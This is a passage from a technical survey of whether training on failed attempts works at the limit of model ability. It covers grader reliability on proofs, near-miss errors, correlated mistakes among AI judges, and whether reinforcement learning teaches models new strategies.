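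## Whether the conditions hold on tasks at the limit of ability

Any algebra teacher can tell which changes to a worked solution of 3(x − 2) = 12 are harmless and which are mistakes. But on a task that is very hard for both the model and the people checking it, perhaps nobody can supply correct labels or point to the faulty step.

### Where the limit lies

Whether a task is at the limit of ability depends on the model and the number of attempts it gets. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable for a model if 64 attempts produce no correct answer. By that definition, 147 of 2,000 competition maths problems were unsolvable for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The label is rough, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average still has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity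 in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded how many attempts a model needed to get its first correct answer. They called a problem "Frontier" if the model needed more than 32 attempts and "Beyond" if 256 weren't enough.

The limit also varies by subject. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians spent over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs by AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem in ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics.

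Graders also have limits, and an answer can be much harder or easier to check than to produce. An expert can need days to check a proof that a model writes in minutes, while a program that took weeks to write may pass a thousand tests in a second. What models can do and what graders can check are both changing quickly. Stronger models have already replaced most of those in the published measurements, so the measurements are better evidence of how a condition can fail than of how often it fails now.

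### Can anyone rank the wrong answers?

Mechanical checkers are the most reliable graders. The proof assistant Lean can confirm a formal proof, and tests can confirm that a program gives the expected outputs. These checkers produce dependable pairs of right and wrong answers, but they can rank two wrong answers only when the task has meaningful partial scores.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant measurement for proofs in ordinary language, because it concerns how wrong a proof is. The researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the expert marks as well as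 the experts agreed with each other.

The two experts' marks typically differed by about 1.1 points. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an expert would put two proofs that deserve marks one point apart in the wrong order about 18% of the time. For proofs three points apart, this would happen less than 1% of the time. So people can probably rank flawed olympiad proofs well if the gap in quality is wide.

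*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders on 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs that models wrote and experts checked. In the last column, an invalid proof counts as correctly graded only if the grader's explanation also matched the experts'.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
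| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

These proofs were harder to judge than a random sample because Kong and colleagues kept ones that an AI grader had judged inconsistently when grading them more than once.

A lenient grader can still label pairs well. Suppose a grader judges one valid and one invalid proof separately, and its two verdicts are independent. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept only the valid proof in 37% of pairs and only the invalid one in 2%, and would give both proofs the same verdict in the rest. With those ties discarded, 94% of its labels would be right, compared with 91% for the stricter GPT-5.5. Developers could get pairs with fairly accurate labels from either model, but would have to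 discard many. This doesn't help when both proofs are invalid, because a grader that accepts one of them has made a mistake.

Generous marking has a similar effect. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. In *MathNet* (2026), four AI graders gave GPT-5 between 82% and 98% on 35 olympiad problems, and a human expert gave it 77%. Raising every score by the same amount would not harm preference labels, but when flawed proofs get full marks, their scores don't distinguish them from sound proofs or from each other.

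Training helps graders considerably. On 94 proofs held back from training, Kong and colleagues' grader accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. Their grader accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses the same rule with a trained version of Nvidia's Nemotron model. On a deliberately difficult set of proofs, its grader accepted about 1% of the incorrect ones, and an independent jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs it accepted. Requiring only 14 approvals out of 16 raised the rate of false acceptances to 17%.

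Long agent work, in which a model takes many steps with tools, is easier to grade one requirement at a time than by comparing whole runs. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an output met a single written requirement. On records of coding agents averaging 49,400 tokens, the best model scored 89.4 and people scored 90.5, where guessing would score 50. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 and people scored 94.5. When standard AI judges compared whole runs on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a command line, they gave equal scores in 27% of comparisons, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026).

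The high score on research reports doesn't measure research judgement. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that called for a subjective preference or had no fixed reference to check against, which left requirements about facts, numbers, logic and format. This excluded questions like whether a research direction is promising, which someone ranking two failed approaches to an open problem would have to answer.

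### Are the wrong answers near misses?

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, gives a way to tell how close a model was to the right answer. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. When a model got one wrong, Rana repeated the question as multiple choice, with the four options in four different orders. If the model picked the right option in at least three orders, Rana classed the original error as a near miss, and otherwise as a gap in knowledge.

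| Model | Share of wrong answers that were near misses |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% |

A model that guessed independently each time would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model's 6% is close to chance.

Rana's test uses "near miss" in a different sense from Winston's. It measures how close the model was to giving the right answer, not how much the wrong answer differs from the right one. If the right answer is Argentina and the model answers Chile, the two answers differ by the same amount however close the model was to answering Argentina. That closeness matters because penalising a wrong answer moves probability to other answers that were already likely. The larger models' near misses are therefore good candidates for such training, and the smallest model's errors are poor ones.

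For each answer, Rana also averaged the model's internal states over the questions that received it, then ranked these averages by their distance from the state for a new question. The right answer typically ranked first or second in near misses and fourth to eighth in gaps. This ranking put a random near miss ahead of a random gap 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 49% to 66% for the model's confidence in its own reply, where 50% is chance. But confidence was the only one of Rana's measures that doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it may be the only one available on a frontier task.

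Short factual questions may also be a poor guide to long tasks. Rana's questions had 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Nobody can write a short list of all the possible proofs of a theorem. A long solution can fail in several places. If it has three independent errors and each has a 60% chance of being a near miss, all three will be near misses 22% of the time.

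Kong and colleagues' study suggests that as models improve, strategy errors make up a larger share of their failures. They sorted failed proofs by type of error for GPT-5.5 and the weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 made far fewer reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and miscalculations (26 against 81), but nearly as many strategy errors, such as misreading the problem or pursuing the wrong goal (41 against 48). Strategy errors were 44% of its failures and 27% of the weaker model's. A proof that pursues the wrong goal is rarely one edit away from a correct one, so the failures that remain in strong models may be less like Winston's near misses.

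*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that at least one run by the models on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark, succeeded on 98.9% of tasks. That figure pools many models, so it doesn't show that any one of them was close to success.

Unclear prompts cause some of the failures that are far from correct. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) found that unclear instructions lowered the quality of both the best and the worst of a model's answers. Rewriting the instructions before collecting pairs mostly improved the models trained on those pairs.

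### Can anyone find the deciding difference?

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct proofs, which produces close pairs with a known difference. They also had a language model plant errors to match a target mark. In a sample of 50, the experts' marks were within one point of the target 83% of the time. This method is a practical way to make near misses for hard problems that someone has already solved, but it can't make them for unsolved problems, because there is no correct proof to alter.

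Finding an error that nobody planted is much harder. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can ruin a proof without any obvious sign, even when every later step follows correctly.

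The first error in a proof may not be the important one. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end, because models often make a small, fixable error before the one that invalidates the proof. Methods such as Step-DPO, which train on the first wrong step, could therefore end up correcting a slip in notation. Other proofs fail because they omit something, such as a case, which leaves a token-level penalty with no tokens to penalize. Such gaps, along with wrong references to earlier steps, accounted for 22% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted.

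In agent work, a failure can come from a bad idea or from a good idea badly carried out. In a shape-packing example from *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), one model proposed ideas and another turned them into programs. A reasonable proposal scored zero because the program used variables before defining them and didn't compile. Training on the score alone would have discouraged the idea, even though a similar one had worked in another program.

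Reinforcement learning can get around this if the model makes many attempts at the same problem and some succeed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows how, using an artificial language in which every step can be checked. The model has to shrink a string of letters to a single letter, using rules such as replacing "dff" with "b". The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so an attempt can succeed even if it contains an invalid step.

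Suppose *n* of *G* attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then encourages or discourages that step in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and five failures. The fraction of successes containing the step minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so training discourages the step. Training on the successes alone would teach the model to repeat it. In the experiment, the model trained only on its successes kept making many invalid steps, while the one trained with GRPO made few.

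This may be the clearest demonstration that models can learn something from failures that they don't learn from successes, and nobody had to locate an error. But the method needs several attempts at each problem, including at least one success. With one success and one failure, the formula gives the same value to every step that appears only in the failure, whether or not that step was the mistake.

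### Do the models share errors?

Geng and colleagues' theorem used teachers whose errors were unrelated to the student's. In practice, graders, answer writers and students are often similar models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges of preference pairs make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

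$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on 400 pairs from the RewardBench test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three judges from three companies were worth 1.4.

Wrong labels in the test could explain part of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and good judges all disagreed with them, the measured errors of judges with 92% accuracy would have a correlation of almost 0.5, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for the small models, but those models make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels have little effect.

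Other tests point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, and the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a specialised judging model and put the same cases to three language models. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected.
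- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will surprise the others too.

Voting can still help. In agent work, Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made verdicts more reliable, though with diminishing returns.

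Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that they shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It also measured how similar the models' texts were by compressing them together. After correcting for chance, the pairs with the least similar texts shared errors about half as often as the pairs with the most similar texts. Developers could use this measure to choose which models write the answers, though it is only modestly related to shared errors.

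Models make more similar errors as they become more able, which is the most worrying pattern for delta learning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports this pattern. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average correlation between errors was about 0.4 for two strong judges and 0.07 for a strong and a weak judge. If the models that write answers follow the same pattern, a strong student is in the theorem's harmful case, in which the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does. Most students in the delta learning experiments improved anyway, but they were small models, and the problem should get worse as the student gets better.

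### Does the model already have the missing idea?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way solved more problems than their base models when each had one try, but often not when each had many. This suggests that the base models could already produce the solutions but rarely did.

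Much of the later evidence supports this. Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to five models, and pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can make a model lose rare solutions that the base model could find with enough tries. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found gains mainly in the first answer, even on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, also concludes that it mostly sharpened existing behaviour, but notes that it didn't test much longer training runs.

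*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and proves that, once a model's strategies have specialised, any update that raises its single-try success must make it less likely to solve at least one problem. However, the proof treats training as changing the weights on a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new one.

Abdulsalam and colleagues have the strongest evidence on the other side, because they knew everything their small model had seen before reinforcement learning. They limited each answer to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 tries, using valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. Qwen3-4B did something similar when simplifying logic circuits.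 It also used one shortcut that it had neither seen demonstrated nor needed in training, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

These shortcuts are new procedures made from known rules. The model could have solved the same problems without them if it had more room to write. So the experiment shows that training can build a method the model practically never used before, but not that it can supply a missing fact or concept. *Composition-RL* (2026) fits this reading. After reinforcement learning on problems that chain two questions together, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original questions.

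Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains much of the disagreement with a simple experiment that uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Qu taught small models one or both operations, sometimes with examples of how to combine them, then used reinforcement learning on problems that needed both. The table shows single-try success before and after reinforcement learning.

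| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, with 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, with 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models could do each operation perfectly but had never solved a test problem in 64 tries. Only Gemma improved. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those successes were apparently enough for it to start learning from.

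So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does if the model has the parts and occasionally combines them, but having the parts wasn't enough by itself. Relatedly, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that studies reporting new abilities often relax some limit, for instance by training for longer or adding solutions from outside.

These experiments are about reinforcement learning, and there is less evidence about preference pairs. A pair can contain text from another model, so the student doesn't have to produce a successful answer itself. If the chosen answer contains the missing idea, the student can learn it, but then it is learning from a correct example. If both answers lack the idea, the pair can at most make the student more likely to combine what it already knows in a useful way.

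### When every attempt fails

Since ordinary reinforcement learning gets nothing from a problem when all the attempts fail, most remedies give the model help until some attempts succeed.

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives the model the opening of a correct solution. On hard MATH problems, this raised the average reward from 0.091 with no opening to 0.790 with the longest one. The model must still learn to solve problems without the opening, and a long opening leaves it little to work out.

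*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes more use of the failure. A second model reads one of the failed attempts alongside a reference solution and writes a hint aimed at that particular error, much as a tutor would. The method rewards hints that lead to some successes and whose benefit carries over when the hint is removed.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for the same number of attempts, guided attempts are better than unguided ones whenever each is more likely to succeed. For example, if unguided attempts succeed one time in a thousand, 16 more of them have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success. If guidance raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance is 81%.

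In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked only 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across the five base models.

All four methods depend on a reference solution or a more capable teacher, so they work at the limit of a model's ability only when a person or another model can already solve the problem. When nobody can solve it, developers have only partial scores, easier versions of the problem, or rankings of failed attempts.

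### Verdicts on three kinds of task

In the table, "checkable" means that a program can decide whether an answer is right. The verdicts on research judgement are the least certain because almost none of the experiments tested it directly.

| Condition | Checkable maths or code | Long agent work | Open-ended research judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can rank two wrong answers | Partly: only where partial scores track real progress | Partly: good on single requirements, weaker on whole runs | Doubtful: no reliable measurement |
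| Wrong answers are near misses | Often for slips, less often for strong models' errors of strategy | Sometimes: other runs often succeed, but may take a different route | Unknown: there may be no right answer to compare with |
| Someone can find the deciding difference | Yes if some attempts succeed or the error was planted; otherwise unreliable | Rarely: ideas and execution fail together | Rarely |
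| Errors are independent | Yes for the checker, no for the models that write the answers | Probably not, though majority voting helps, with diminishing returns | No: forecasting errors are strongly shared |
| The model has the missing idea | Often, and repeated sampling can give evidence of it | Probably often, but sampling long runs is expensive | Unknown: a failure to find an idea looks the same as lacking it |
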